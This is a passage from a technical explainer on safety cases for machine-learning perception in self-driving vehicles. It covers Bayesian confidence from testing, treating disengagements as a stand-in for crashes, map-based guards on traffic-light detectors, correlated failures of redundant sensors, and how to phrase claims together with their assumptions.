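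The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes more than 10,000 simulated scenarios and a limited set of tests with a real vehicle, which confirmed that perception got worse as expected. That is enough to choose conditions for further tests, but not to justify copying a simulated miss rate into a safety case.

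More simulated runs also cannot make up for a shortage of real ones. In the invented example, 190 successes in 200 real approaches give 95% confidence that the success rate is at least about 92%. A million further simulated approaches would measure the success rate in simulation very precisely, but every run would share the simulator's errors.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If developers can't simply add simulated successes to the count of real ones, they need another way to use them as evidence. They can use a simpler form of conservative Bayesian inference, Salako and Zhao's method for doubtful independence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops a version for road vehicles.

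An assessor chooses a demanding target ε for the miss rate and states, before the test, the probability θ that the sensor meets it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation would need a prior distribution over all possible miss rates, and choosing one for convenience would add assumptions that nobody can defend. The conservative method considers every prior distribution consistent with θ and ε and uses the one that gives the claim the least support.

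A sensor with miss rate x succeeds on n independent demands with probability (1 − x)^n. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each possible rate after the test is its prior probability multiplied by this factor. Confidence in a miss rate of at most p is the weight of all rates up to p divided by the total weight. For a claim p that is less demanding than ε, the worst prior follows in three steps:

- The probability θ belongs to rates between 0 and ε, which all support the claim. The worst prior gives them as little weight as possible. Since (1 − x)^n falls as x rises, it puts all of θ at ε, with weight θ(1 − ε)^n.
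- The remaining 1 − θ belongs to rates above ε. Any part of it between ε and p would also support the claim, so the worst prior puts nothing there.
- All of the 1 − θ therefore lies above p. It does the most damage where its weight is largest, which is only just above p, and the weight there is (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n.

The lowest confidence is then

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

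The effect of each test is easier to see in odds. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by (1 − ε)/(1 − p). With p = 1% and ε = 0.1%, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at odds of 9 to 1, and 100 successes multiply them by 2.47, to about 22 to 1, or 96% confidence. An assessor with θ = 0.1 starts at 1 to 9 and needs 569 successes to reach 19 to 1, or 95% confidence.

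| θ | Confidence after 100 successes | Successes needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22% | 569 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 326 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 232 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 83 |

The classical rule requires 299 tests, so with these values the prior evidence reduces the number needed only if θ is above about 0.56. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, though, because only the Bayesian confidence is a probability that this particular sensor is adequate.

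Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a vehicle must drive without a death to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that it is as safe as American drivers were in 2013. The classical method requires 275 million miles. The distance falls to 69 million miles if the assessor was already 90% sure that the vehicle was a hundred times safer than those drivers, but rises to 476 million if the assessor was only 10% sure of this.

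The method never gives any confidence that the miss rate is below ε, because the worst-case prior assigns no probability to rates below ε. An assessor whose target ε was 0.1% can't conclude that the rate is under 0.05%, even after a million successes.

If the prior allows a sensor that never misses, the worst prior puts all of θ at a miss rate of zero. One miss rules out that rate, so the confidence drops to zero and stays there. Assessors avoid this by stating a minimum below which no real sensor's miss rate could fall. With a minimum of 0.01% and θ = 0.9, one miss raises the number of demands needed for 95% confidence from 83 to 539, more than the 473 that the classical rule requires.

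Developers may also want credit for tests in another city. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, add a probability φ that the vehicle fails no more often in the new city than in the old one. Take a sensor with θ = 0.9 that has succeeded on 100 approaches in the first city. For 95% confidence in a 1% miss rate in the second, their formula requires this many successes there:

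| φ, the probability that the second city is no harder | Successes needed in the second city |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 95% | 85 |
| 80% | 217 |

If the developers could defend θ = 0.9 for the second city directly, they would need 83 tests. At φ = 95%, they need slightly more. The most pessimistic explanation for a good record in the first city is that the city was easy.

Developers could apply the same formula with a simulator in place of the first city, but they would have to be almost certain that the sensor misses no more often on the road than in the simulator. That certainty is hard to justify because simulators tend to leave out the clutter, dirt and odd clothing that cause misses.

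### What could justify θ

Zhao and colleagues would look at similar systems that passed the same checks and start from the share that turned out to be as good as hoped after long use. Failure-free simulation could raise that figure a little. They expect the best support to come from conventionally verified safety subsystems without machine learning, though these subsystems support a claim about the whole vehicle more than one about the sensor.

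Building a track record for learned sensors takes a lot of testing. Showing that just one earlier sensor met the 0.1% target would have taken nearly 3,000 demands without a miss. The sensors would also have to be comparable in task, camera, threshold and operating conditions. Even if 18 of 20 comparable sensors had met the target, the 95% lower bound on the true share that meet it would be only 72%. With θ = 0.72, the test needs about 220 successes instead of 83.

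Without such a record, assessors have to ask experts. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal elicitation methods, which nuclear risk assessments have used where data were scarce. An interviewer might describe several possible test results and ask the experts how surprising each would be, given how the developers built and checked the sensor. These methods are meant to make the judgement open and repeatable and to reduce bias, since there is no objectively correct θ for the experts to find.

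The objection that all this is only judgement expressed as a number is strong when θ is large. An assessor with θ = 0.9 was 90% sure before the first test, and 100 successes added only six percentage points. At θ = 0.95, the claim reaches 95% confidence without any tests. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues themselves called supporting sufficiently strong prior beliefs an unsolved problem.

The method at least shows how much depends on the judgement. A reviewer who would accept θ = 0.7 but not 0.9 can see from the table that the developers need 232 successes. After 569 successes, anyone whose θ was at least 0.1 should have 95% confidence, so they don't need to agree on its exact value. The classical rule depends on judgement too. Like the conservative method, it requires someone to decide that the demands were independent and represented the vehicle's real use.

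Developers should fix θ before they see the test results, preferably with independent assessors. They also have to count each piece of evidence only once, so simulated runs that helped to raise θ can't also be among the n successes.

### When disengagements stand in for crashes

A correct calculation can still support the wrong claim if it counts a substitute for the event that matters. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a claim, with 95% confidence, that a self-driving car averages at most 89 crashes per million miles. The evidence is 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles. A disengagement occurs when the human safety driver takes over or the system hands back control.

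They do not show the calculation, but the figure matches a Poisson bound with every disengagement counted as a crash. The Poisson distribution describes counts of independent events that occur at a constant average rate. The upper bound is the expected number μ for which a count of 110 or fewer would have only a 5% chance:

sum over i from 0 to 110 of e^(−μ) × μ^i / i! = 5%

The solution is about 128.9. Elsewhere the Adelard report gives a rate of 76 disengagements per million miles, which implies that the cars drove about 1.45 million miles. Dividing 128.9 by 1.45 gives a bound of about 89 per million miles. That is 19 to 45 times the rate the report quotes for conventional American cars, which is 2 to 4.7 crashes per million miles.

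Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, in which about one in five manual disengagements would have led to a collision. If that share held for all 110 disengagements, there would have been 22 crashes, and the same calculation would give a bound of about 22 per million miles. Driving twice as far with the same rate of disengagements would lower the original bound only from 89 to 85. The choice of what to count therefore matters far more here than sampling error, and the 95% covers only sampling error.

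Counting every disengagement as a crash looks safely pessimistic, but that isn't guaranteed. The rate of crashes without a safety driver has two parts:

crash rate = (disengagement rate × share that would have ended in a crash) + rate of crashes with no disengagement beforehand

The bound overstates the first part and leaves out the second. Zhao and colleagues point out that the car and the driver may both miss a dangerous situation that happens to end well, so it never enters the record. Some manufacturers also leave out manual disengagements they consider unnecessary.

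The disengagement record also depends on the drivers. A nervous driver takes over more often, and a driver who has come to trust the car may react too late. A company could lower its disengagement rate by telling drivers to intervene less, which would make the tests more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues therefore reject the rate as an indicator of safety, though they find it useful for planning tests.

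With the full logs, developers could replay each disengagement to estimate whether a crash would have followed, and search the remaining miles for close calls that nobody noticed. They would then need an upper bound for each part of the formula. Without that work, the 110 events support a narrower claim. If the reports are complete and the rate was constant, disengagements with these cars, drivers and roads average at most 89 per million miles, at 95% confidence.

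## Showing what a guard or a second sensor adds

Developers can add a guard or a second sensor when the ML sensor is too weak by itself, but the safety case then has to show how much the addition contributes. Adelard claims that a GPS guard cuts false positive traffic light detections by 80%. The evidence comes from the same study that supports the Vitória claim.

### How the map filter works

The guard in that study is a filter that compares the detector's boxes with a map of traffic lights. Possatti and colleagues apply it to every image in these steps:

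1. The car works out its position. If a group of mapped lights that applies to its lane is within 100 metres, the detector searches the image.
2. The software projects each mapped light into the image as a point and draws a circle around it, the outline of an imaginary sphere with a radius of 1.5 metres.
3. It discards every box whose centre lies outside all the circles.
4. Of the remaining boxes, it takes the one closest to a projected light and reports its colour, with yellow counted as red.
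5. If no box remains, it reports "off", and the car slows down and stops if necessary.

When the map shows no light within 100 metres, the system reports "none" and the car drives on.

The name "GPS guard" is misleading, because GPS only supplies the starting position, which the car then corrects by matching its LiDAR scans with a stored map. The corrected position is accurate to about 0.28 metres along the road and 0.14 metres across it. The filter needs that accuracy because, at 100 metres, the circle has a radius of only about seven pixels in the shrunken image. An ordinary GPS receiver can be off by several metres, which would move the circle off the light and make the filter discard a correct box. A heading error of one degree would do the same, since it shifts the projected point by 1.75 metres at that distance.

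The filter also needs a map that somebody has checked by hand. To build it, Possatti and colleagues drove the route, ran the detector on the recording and collected the LiDAR points that fell inside its boxes. Clusters of these points gave the positions of possible lights, and a person deleted the false ones and those that did not apply to the lane. Because the detector helps to make the map later used to check it, both can fail for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. If the detector misses a light throughout the mapping run and the person doesn't notice the gap, the map will omit that light. On the road, the system would then report "none" and the car would not slow down.

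The filter checks the direction of a box but not its distance. On a flat, straight road with signals four metres above the camera, a signal up to 160 metres away falls inside the circle for one at 100 metres. If the detector misses the nearer light, the system can report the colour of the farther one. The filter doesn't check colour either, so it cannot reject a correctly placed box with the wrong label. The 13 images in which the system read a red light as green all passed the filter. More generally, as Bloomfield and colleagues point out, a guard that checks whether outputs are within limits won't catch a wrong output within those limits.

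The map may be most useful when the detector misses a light, a benefit the published claim leaves out. A detector alone cannot distinguish a missed light from a road with no light, but the map shows where a light should be. When the system could not read a red light, it usually reported "off", so the car would have slowed down. But it also reported "off" in about 5.6% of the images of green lights, where slowing down would have been unnecessary.

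### Where the 80% may come from

Bloomfield and colleagues do not derive the 80%. The published results allow several rough comparisons between the detector's boxes in Vitória and the complete system's readings. The false share is the percentage of detections or readings that are wrong, or 100% minus the precision.

| Comparison | False share, detector alone | False share, with the map | Reduction |
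|---|---|---|---|
| Green readings, threshold 0.2 | 39.1% | 5.4% | 86% |
| Red and green readings, threshold 0.2 | 39.1% | 2.3% | 94% |
| Green readings, leaving out images with no light in range | 39.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Detector at threshold 0.5, green readings at 0.2 | 30.5% | 6% | 80% |

The last row uses the 94% precision that Bloomfield and colleagues quote for green readings. It gives exactly the published figure, but it compares two different thresholds, and the match may be a coincidence. They may also have rounded 86% down.

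The result in the third row depends heavily on a few images. Of the system's 2,935 green readings, 159 were wrong, and 146 of those came from images that the annotators had labelled as having no light in range. The system can report green only when its map shows a light within 100 metres, so these errors are probably disagreements about when the car came into range or passed the light, rather than false detections. All but two come from the run along the whole avenue, where they add up to nine seconds.

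None of these rows measures the filter's effect. The detector's precision is calculated over boxes, and a real light counts as a false positive if its box fits badly. For the complete system, precision is calculated over images, with only one reading per image and no check on how well the box fits. If the detector draws one correct box and four false ones, even choosing one box at random would remove most of the false ones. Possatti and colleagues tested the complete system only with the map, so the number of false readings without it is unknown.

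The claim is also about the number of false positives, while the table shows their share. On the Vitória images at the lower threshold, the detector drew about 3,115 correct boxes and 2,003 false ones. If a filter kept all the correct boxes and reduced the false share to 5.4%, about 180 false boxes would remain, 91% fewer than before.

A developer who accepts the 80% reduction in false positives cannot also apply it to the complete system's results. Those results, which support the claim that the system recognises 95% of traffic lights, already include the map filter, so taking off another 80% of the false positives would count the filter's effect twice.

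### Testing with and without the guard

A sound test runs the same demands twice, once with the guard and once without. This would have been easy in Vitória, because the car's software can replay a recorded drive. Here is an invented result for 1,000 detector readings, each from a different approach or stretch of road.

| Reading by the detector alone | Guard keeps it | Guard removes it |
|---|---|---|
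| 950 correct | 930 | 20 |
| 50 false | 10 | 40 |

The guard removed 40 of the 50 false readings, or 80%. If the 50 are independent, this gives 95% confidence that the true reduction is at least about 68%. The guard would have to remove 45 of the 50 to support a claim, at the same confidence, that the reduction is at least 80%. A test with only 14 false readings could also support that claim if the guard removed all 14.

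The 50 false readings are not independent if many of them have the same cause. If a red shop sign causes a false reading every morning for a month, a map filter will remove all 30 or none, so the testers should count the sign once. They should also report how many false readings remain, which the published claim omits. In the example, ten remain per 1,000, with 95% confidence that the long-run figure is below about 17.

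The top row of the table shows that the guard discarded 20 of the 950 correct readings, or 2.1%, with an upper bound of about 3% at 95% confidence. If the detector alone found 95% of lights, the guarded sensor finds 93%, and the safety case has to use the lower figure. The check in the SMIRK braking system had the same kind of drawback, since it removed most false positives but also rejected real pedestrians.

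The guarded detector should be compared with one tuned to run without a guard, since developers would probably tune the two differently. In Vitória, raising the score threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 removed about 37% of the false boxes and 8% of the correct ones. The guard's contribution is only its improvement over the best threshold the developers could have used without it.

Replayed recordings cannot show how the guard affects the drive. When a guard makes the car slow down, the camera records different images and the driver behind has to react. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, cites an experiment in which simulated driving revealed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. The survey therefore recommends evaluating a guard inside the system that will use it. For the map filter, testers would count unnecessary stops per 100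 kilometres with and without it. The filter can cause such stops by discarding a correct green reading and prevent them by discarding a false red one, so it could raise or lower the total.

### Weighing safety against availability

A guard that rejected every reading would remove all the false ones, and the car would never move. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that make this trade visible. The developers first write two scoring rules, one for how safe the outcome of each reading is and one for how well the system carries out its task. They then average over a test set that represents the operating conditions:

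- Safety gain is the safety score with the guard minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score that perfect perception would achieve minus the score with the guard.
- Availability cost is the task score without the guard minus the score with it.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the sensor without a guard. Under the simplest scoring, every false reading that reaches the car reduces safety by one unit, and every correct reading that the guard rejects reduces availability by one unit. The guard in the invented test then has a safety gain of 0.040, a residual hazard of 0.010 and an availability cost of 0.020.

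This scoring treats all errors as equally harmful, which they are not. Suppose five of the 50 false readings report a red light as green, and the other 45 report red lights that don't exist. A map filter can remove 40 of the 45 but none of the five, because those five are at the locations of real lights. If a false green counts as one unit of hazard and a phantom red as 0.02, the filter reduces false readings by 80% but total hazard by 14%, from 5.9 units to 5.1.

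Wrong rejections can be dangerous too, since a car that stops at a green light may be hit from behind. Guerin and colleagues designed the safety score to include such effects, and Bloomfield and colleagues list "overzealous guards" among the reasons to doubt a guarded system. If each of the 20 wrongly rejected readings causes an unnecessary stop that adds 0.02 units of hazard, the guard reduces the total hazard by only 7%, to 5.5 units. The weights are a judgement, but the developers have to write them down, so a reviewer can change them and check whether the guard is still worthwhile.

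*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the measures to a camera-based detector that helps aircraft land. Without guards, the detector made errors on about 20% of the images. Three guards together caught about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. If that figure is the share of all images that were usable but rejected, the guards rejected about three good images for every bad one they caught. That ratio may be tolerable high above the runway, where another image follows at once, but less so just before touchdown.

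### Retraining changes what the guard is worth

A guard's figures apply only to the detector it was tested with. Guerin and colleagues say that the same guard may perform differently with another model or in another operating domain. The reason is that the rate of false readings reaching the car is a product:

false readings that remain = false readings by the detector × share of them that the guard fails to catch

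The second factor depends on which errors the detector makes, and retraining changes those errors. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports simulations of a vehicle with a learned controller and a separate safety monitor that triggers emergency action in hazardous situations. In these simulations, improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. A round of training could even make the vehicle less safe while making the controller's own behaviour safer.

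The same thing can happen to the map filter. Suppose that retraining reduces the detector's false readings from 50 to 20 per 1,000, mostly by eliminating boxes on shop signs and brake lights, which the filter would have removed anyway, but also introduces a few new colour errors. If the filter now removes only six of the 20, 14 reach the car, compared with ten before, so the guarded system is worse even though the detector makes 60% fewer false readings. A developer who assumed that the filter would still remove 80% of them would have predicted that only four would reach the car.

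Developers therefore need to repeat the test after every retraining. They can use the old recordings if those still represent the operating conditions and if nobody used them to train the new version. Sorting the errors by whether the guard can catch them also helps. For a position filter, the number of colour errors on real lights is a better warning than the total number of false positives.

### When two cameras miss the same car

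A second sensor can reduce misses or false positives, depending on how the software combines the two. For example, suppose two cameras each detect 85% of vehicles, with independent errors. If the software accepts a detection from either camera, it finds 97.75% of vehicles but also accepts the false positives of both. If it requires a detection from both cameras, it rejects most false positives but finds only 72.25% of vehicles.

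Another example claim in the Adelard report uses the first rule. It says that the probability of both cameras missing a vehicle is 2%, given that each has a detection rate of 85%. The calculation is 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so the published figure is slightly too low even if the errors are independent. If they are correlated, it is much too low. For two sensors with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses,

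probability that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation between misses | Both cameras miss | Share of one camera's misses that the other also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 6.1% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 9.9% | 66% |
| 1 | 15% | 100% |

Changes in light alone can produce a correlation of 0.3 between two cameras' misses. Suppose each camera misses 5% of vehicles by day and 55% in the dark, and a fifth of the demands occur in the dark. Each camera's average miss rate is then 15%. If the cameras' errors are independent within each condition, the share of vehicles missed by both is 0.25% by day and 30% in the dark, or 6.25% overall. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.31. According to a note to the Adelard claim, the probability depends on conditions such as weather and time of day, and a worst-case figure is recommended where possible. Here the worst-case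 figure would be 30%, fifteen times the claimed one.

Bloomfield and colleagues require evidence of independence for this claim, or at least a limit on the dependence. One of their examples is that sensor failures "have been observed to be independent with 90% confidence". A test can't support that wording, because finding no sign of dependence doesn't show that there is none. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of objects, with a correlation of 0.1. Both will miss the same object about 0.11% of the time, eleven times the rate for independent sensors. Yet a test with 1,000 objects has about a one in three chance of containing no joint misses.

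If the two sensors never both miss the same object in 1,000 independent demands, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 0.3%. This limit is thirty times the 0.01% they would get by multiplying the two miss rates, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the errors are related.

### Majority votes

With more sensors, the software can go by what most of them report. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that if five independent sensors each have a precision and recall of 0.9, the majority has a precision and recall of 0.991. The recall is right. It is the probability that at least three of the five detect the object:

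10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The precision does not follow in the same way, because it also depends on how often there is nothing to detect. Suppose the sensors check a set of places, some of which contain an object. A sensor with a recall and precision of 0.9 reports one false object for every nine real ones it finds. If empty places are common, each sensor gives a false alarm at only a small share of them, so three sensors will rarely give one at the same place. If empty places are rare, each sensor must be wrong about most of them.

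| Places that contain an object | False alarms per empty place, each sensor | Precision of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 10% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |

The published figure is correct only when half of the places contain an object. Most places on a road are empty, so the precision of five independent sensors would be higher there than the published figure. A safety case should calculate the majority's false alarm rate per empty place, or per kilometre, and derive the precision from that if anyone needs it.

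Correlation between the sensors' errors matters more than this slip. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes two statistical models for sensors that vote. The binomial model, which gives the 0.991, assumes that the sensors' errors are independent. The beta-binomial model lets the probability of a miss vary from one demand to the next but gives every sensor the same probability on a given demand, so a vehicle that is hard for one sensor to detect is hard for all of them. If each sensor detects 90% of objects, the beta-binomial model gives the majority of five a detection rate of 97.1% at a correlation of 0.1, and 93.6% at 0.3.

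*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) reports experiments that can be used to check the two models. The experiments used groups of five networks trained to recognise handwritten characters. In one experiment, all five saw the same image of a letter. In another, each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, as a crude substitute for different sensors. The table compares the results with each model's predictions from the average accuracy and correlation.

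| Task | One network, average | Correlation | Majority, binomial | Majority, beta-binomial | Majority, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, same image | 91% | 0.67 | 99.4% | 92% | 92% |
| Digits, five views | 75% | 0.24 | 90% | 81% | 82% |

On the letters, the majority vote was hardly better than a single network. All five networks were wrong on about 4% of the images, whereas with independent errors they would all have been wrong on fewer than one in 100,000. This casts doubt on another of the Adelard examples, a claim that most algorithms in a group detect a traffic light with a probability of 99%. The different views of the digits helped more, but the majority vote still achieved only about half the improvement that independent errors would have brought.

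### Testing each channel separately

If two perception channels were independent, developers could prove a very low joint miss rate with relatively little testing. The driver-assistance company Mobileye is known for this argument, with cameras as one channel and radar and LiDAR as the other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar argument for sensing subsystems that are both redundant and independent. Neither subsystem has to be nearly perfect, because the vehicle is in danger only when both fail together.

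If the two channels miss objects independently, testing them separately takes about 1/400 as many demands as testing the complete system. To show with 95% confidence that the channels jointly miss at most one object in a million, developers testing the complete system need about three million demands without a joint miss. Developers testing the channels separately need to show only that each misses at most one object in a thousand. This takes about 3,700 demands per channel without a miss, at 97.5% confidence for each channel to keep the total risk of error at 5%.

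Each channel must be able to trigger the vehicle's response by itself. If one network combines the camera and radar signals before detecting anything, there are no separate channels to test. Letting either channel trigger braking also means that the vehicle brakes for false alarms from both, which makes a limit on ghost braking harder to meet.

Gottschalk and colleagues accept the arithmetic but dispute the independence. When p is small, the earlier formula becomes approximately

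joint miss rate ≈ ρ × p + p²

If p is one in a thousand and the correlation is only 0.01, the joint miss rate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the target. The correlation has to be about as small as p for the joint miss rate to come close to the target.

Proving that the correlation is so small takes about as much data as testing the complete system. If the camera misses one object in a thousand, a joint miss rate of one in a million requires the radar to miss at most one in a thousand of the objects that the camera misses. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 camera misses, which requires about three million demands.

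Gottschalk and colleagues also calculate the effect for German road deaths. In their most favourable case, direct evidence that an automated car's perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations far higher than 0.01. When two networks saw the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74 if they had been trained on the same data, and 0.57 to 0.66 if each had been trained on its own data. Giving the networks different structures or starting weights barely changed the correlation. The researchers then penalised one network during training for repeating the other's mistakes. A strong penalty brought the correlation on handwritten letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to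 72%.

These experiments used tiny pictures of letters, digits, animals and machines, and Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't transfer directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. A radar does not need daylight, so its misses should correlate less with a camera's than those of a second network that uses the same picture. The measured values are therefore weak evidence against the two-channel design. The other half of their reply does not depend on the experiments and applies to any sensors. A claim of one in a million needs a reason to believe that the correlation is nearly zero, and a feasible road test cannot supply it.

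### Looking for shared causes

Developers then have to use the design to argue that the channels are independent, by finding the causes that could affect both and removing as many as they can. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does this for driverless freight trains. Two channels detect obstacles on the track, one with a neural network and the other with software that testers can check by examining its control flow. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and they do not communicate with each other. This prevents most hardware faults from affecting both channels, but both still use cameras, so fog, snow or a sandstorm can blind them at the same time. The paper treats bad weather as a common cause that the design can't remove.

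The two programs might also judge images similarly. The paper proposes a statistical test for this, and if the test shows dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. Using the test to prompt corrections is sensible, but a negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one, for the same reason as in the example with 1,000 objects.

Using different kinds of sensor prevents some of the shared failures caused by weather, but the sensors can still fail together for other reasons. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which classifies faults in cameras, LiDAR and radar, finds it reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently under isolated environmental effects, such as sunlight that blinds a camera while the radar keeps measuring distance. The assumption is less reasonable for software faults that freeze or delay the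 data before the channels are combined. Calibration faults are harder to notice, because each sensor appears to work normally while the positions it reports no longer match those from the others.

Some causes of shared failure are outside the vehicle's electronics. A parked van hides a child from the camera, the LiDAR and usually the radar. If both channels were trained on recordings with no wheelchair users, both may fail to recognise one. Possatti and colleagues' map filter shares its detector with the system it checks, and an error in the vehicle's estimated position would affect every component that uses the map. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer. They recommend justifying an estimate of any remaining dependence and including it in the calculation.

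Published joint miss rates for real cameras, radars and LiDARs seem to be rare, so developers will usually have to measure their own. An efficient way is to take the objects one channel misses and count how many the other also misses. Suppose the camera misses 100 vehicles during a night test, each on a separate approach, and the radar misses 10 of them. At 95% confidence, the radar misses at most about 16% of the vehicles that the camera misses at night. If the camera misses at most 20% of vehicles at night, also at 95% confidence, the joint miss rate is at most about 3.3%. Confidence in that figure is 90%, because each of the two bounds can be wrong 5% of the time. The figure doesn't assume that the channels are independent, but developers need a separate one for each condition in which both might perform poorly.

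## Writing the claim into the argument with its assumptions and doubts

The joint miss rate of 3.3% in the last example holds for one camera and one radar, at night, with 90% confidence. If any of these details disappears when somebody copies the figure into the safety case, the claim becomes stronger than its evidence. A fixed sentence form helps to prevent this, because a reader can see when a slot is empty:

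> In [environment], [sensor, software version and score threshold] gives [correct response] on at least [rate] of [demands], with [level] confidence, based on [evidence]. The claim does not cover [exclusions].

The correct response needs a deadline, such as "before the car is 25 metres away". The claim's description of the environment should cover the conditions that the testers sampled and cite their record of those conditions. The exclusions are conditions that a reader might otherwise assume the claim covers. Each exclusion needs a way to keep the vehicle from operating in that condition. If the claim excludes heavy rain, either a rain sensor or a dispatcher has to stop the service when it rains heavily. The claim also needs a second sentence of the same form for false alarms.

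### The three published claims, rewritten

The Vitória claim was that the system correctly identifies 95% of the city's traffic lights, with 60% confidence. The clearest evidence for it is the five approaches in the shorter test runs, which support this version:

> This claim covers the system of Possatti and colleagues with its published network and map and a score threshold of 0.2. On at least 55% of approaches at up to 40 km/h in the mapped lanes of Dante Michelini avenue, the system reads the signal's colour correctly at least once before the car is 26 metres away. The confidence is 95%, based on five successes in five approaches and assuming the approaches were independent. The claim excludes other streets, temporary signals, night, rain and snow.

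The claim now covers one avenue instead of the whole city, and "correctly identifies" now means one correct reading in time to brake gently. The rate fell partly because the confidence is higher. At the original 60% confidence, the same five approaches would support a rate of 83%. Neither rate is high enough for an operator to run a service, but the developers can now see that they need a larger test on more streets.

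The pedestrian claim loses more. The evidence supports only a statement about a past test:

In the seven MOT16 test videos, the Person of Interest tracker, using its own detector, followed 81% of the 759 annotated tracks for at least a fifth of the time each was in view.

The claim no longer includes the one-second condition or the word "identifies". The confidence slot is empty because the videos are not a sample of the streets any particular vehicle would drive on.

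*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes a measured claim, which the evidence directly supports, from the useful claim that a safety case needs. Developers need a theory to get from the measured claim to the useful one. For the tracker, the theory would have to explain why tracking a person for a fifth of a video means that a car would detect them in time to brake. Nobody has such a theory, so the evidence supports only the measured claim.

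The guard claim, an 80% reduction in false positives, has no direct evidence because Possatti and colleagues never ran the complete system without its map. The test supports a count of the errors that remained:

> In the five test runs on the avenue, with the map and a score threshold of 0.2, 159 of the system's 2,935 green readings were wrong.

The developers can also claim that the filter, by design, discards every box whose centre lies outside the circles around the mapped lights. They can support this by reviewing and testing ordinary code, so the claim needs no rate and holds on any street. Bloomfield and Rushby consider arguments of this kind stronger in general than probabilistic ones. In their example, the argument that a civil nuclear reactor can't explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material is much stronger than a calculation that a dangerous arrangement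 of the material is unlikely. The design claim for the filter is narrower than the published one, though, because it doesn't cover false readings inside the circles.

### The argument behind a traffic-light claim

Suppose the developers in Vitória run a better test. They list the signalled junctions that the vehicle will use and draw 59 daytime approaches at random from the planned timetable, and the system reads the signal in time on all of them. They can then claim, with 95% confidence, that the system reads the signal in time on at least 95% of the daytime approaches in that service.

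The top claim of the argument is that the sensor recognises traffic lights well enough for this vehicle. Three steps support it, each a standard type in the notation Bloomfield and colleagues use. The first replaces "well enough" with the full sentence, including the 95%. The second calculates the rate and the confidence from 59 successes in 59 approaches. The third connects that count to the test log.

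Each step also needs a side claim, a statement that justifies it. The first step is sound only if 95% is enough, which the developers have to show from the vehicle's hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that writers often leave side claims out of an outline to keep it short, but a real safety case has to state and support them. Four of these side claims matter most here.

| Side claim | Evidence that would support it | Consequence if it is false |
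|---|---|---|
| The approaches represent the service | List of junctions, method of the random draw, record of test conditions | The rate holds only in the conditions sampled |
| The labels are correct | A second person labels every approach without seeing the first labels or the system's readings | Some of the successes may be misses |
| Retraining did no harm | Replay of the recorded approaches with the new version | The rate belongs to a network that the vehicle no longer uses |
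| The map is current | The city's record of signal works, compared with the date of the map | The car may not slow for a signal that the map omits |

A single labelling error can noticeably weaken the claim. If the second person finds that one of the 59 successes was really a miss, confidence that the rate is at least 95% drops from 95% to 80%.

An old map lowers the rate itself. Suppose the testers used a fresh map, and the city adds or moves signals on 1% of the approaches between map updates. In the worst case, the system fails on all of that 1% as well as on the 5% that the claim already allows, so the developers can claim a rate of only 94% just before the next update.

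The Adelard report includes a side claim that fine-tuning a general-purpose YOLO detector for traffic lights did not make it worse. This claim is necessary only when the evidence comes from a different version of the network. If the testers used the fine-tuned version, the rate they measured already includes the effect of fine-tuning. The claim becomes necessary again at the next update. The developers should then compare the versions approach by approach, because the new version could fix failures on five approaches and introduce failures on five others without changing the average.

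The argument also relies on the second labeller, the city's records and the software that counted the successes. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that demanding evidence about evidence can go on forever. In practice, developers stop at facts that both they and the assessor accept, and write those facts down as assumptions.

### Two ways to doubt a claim

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its support. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which give reason to believe that the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which give reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false.

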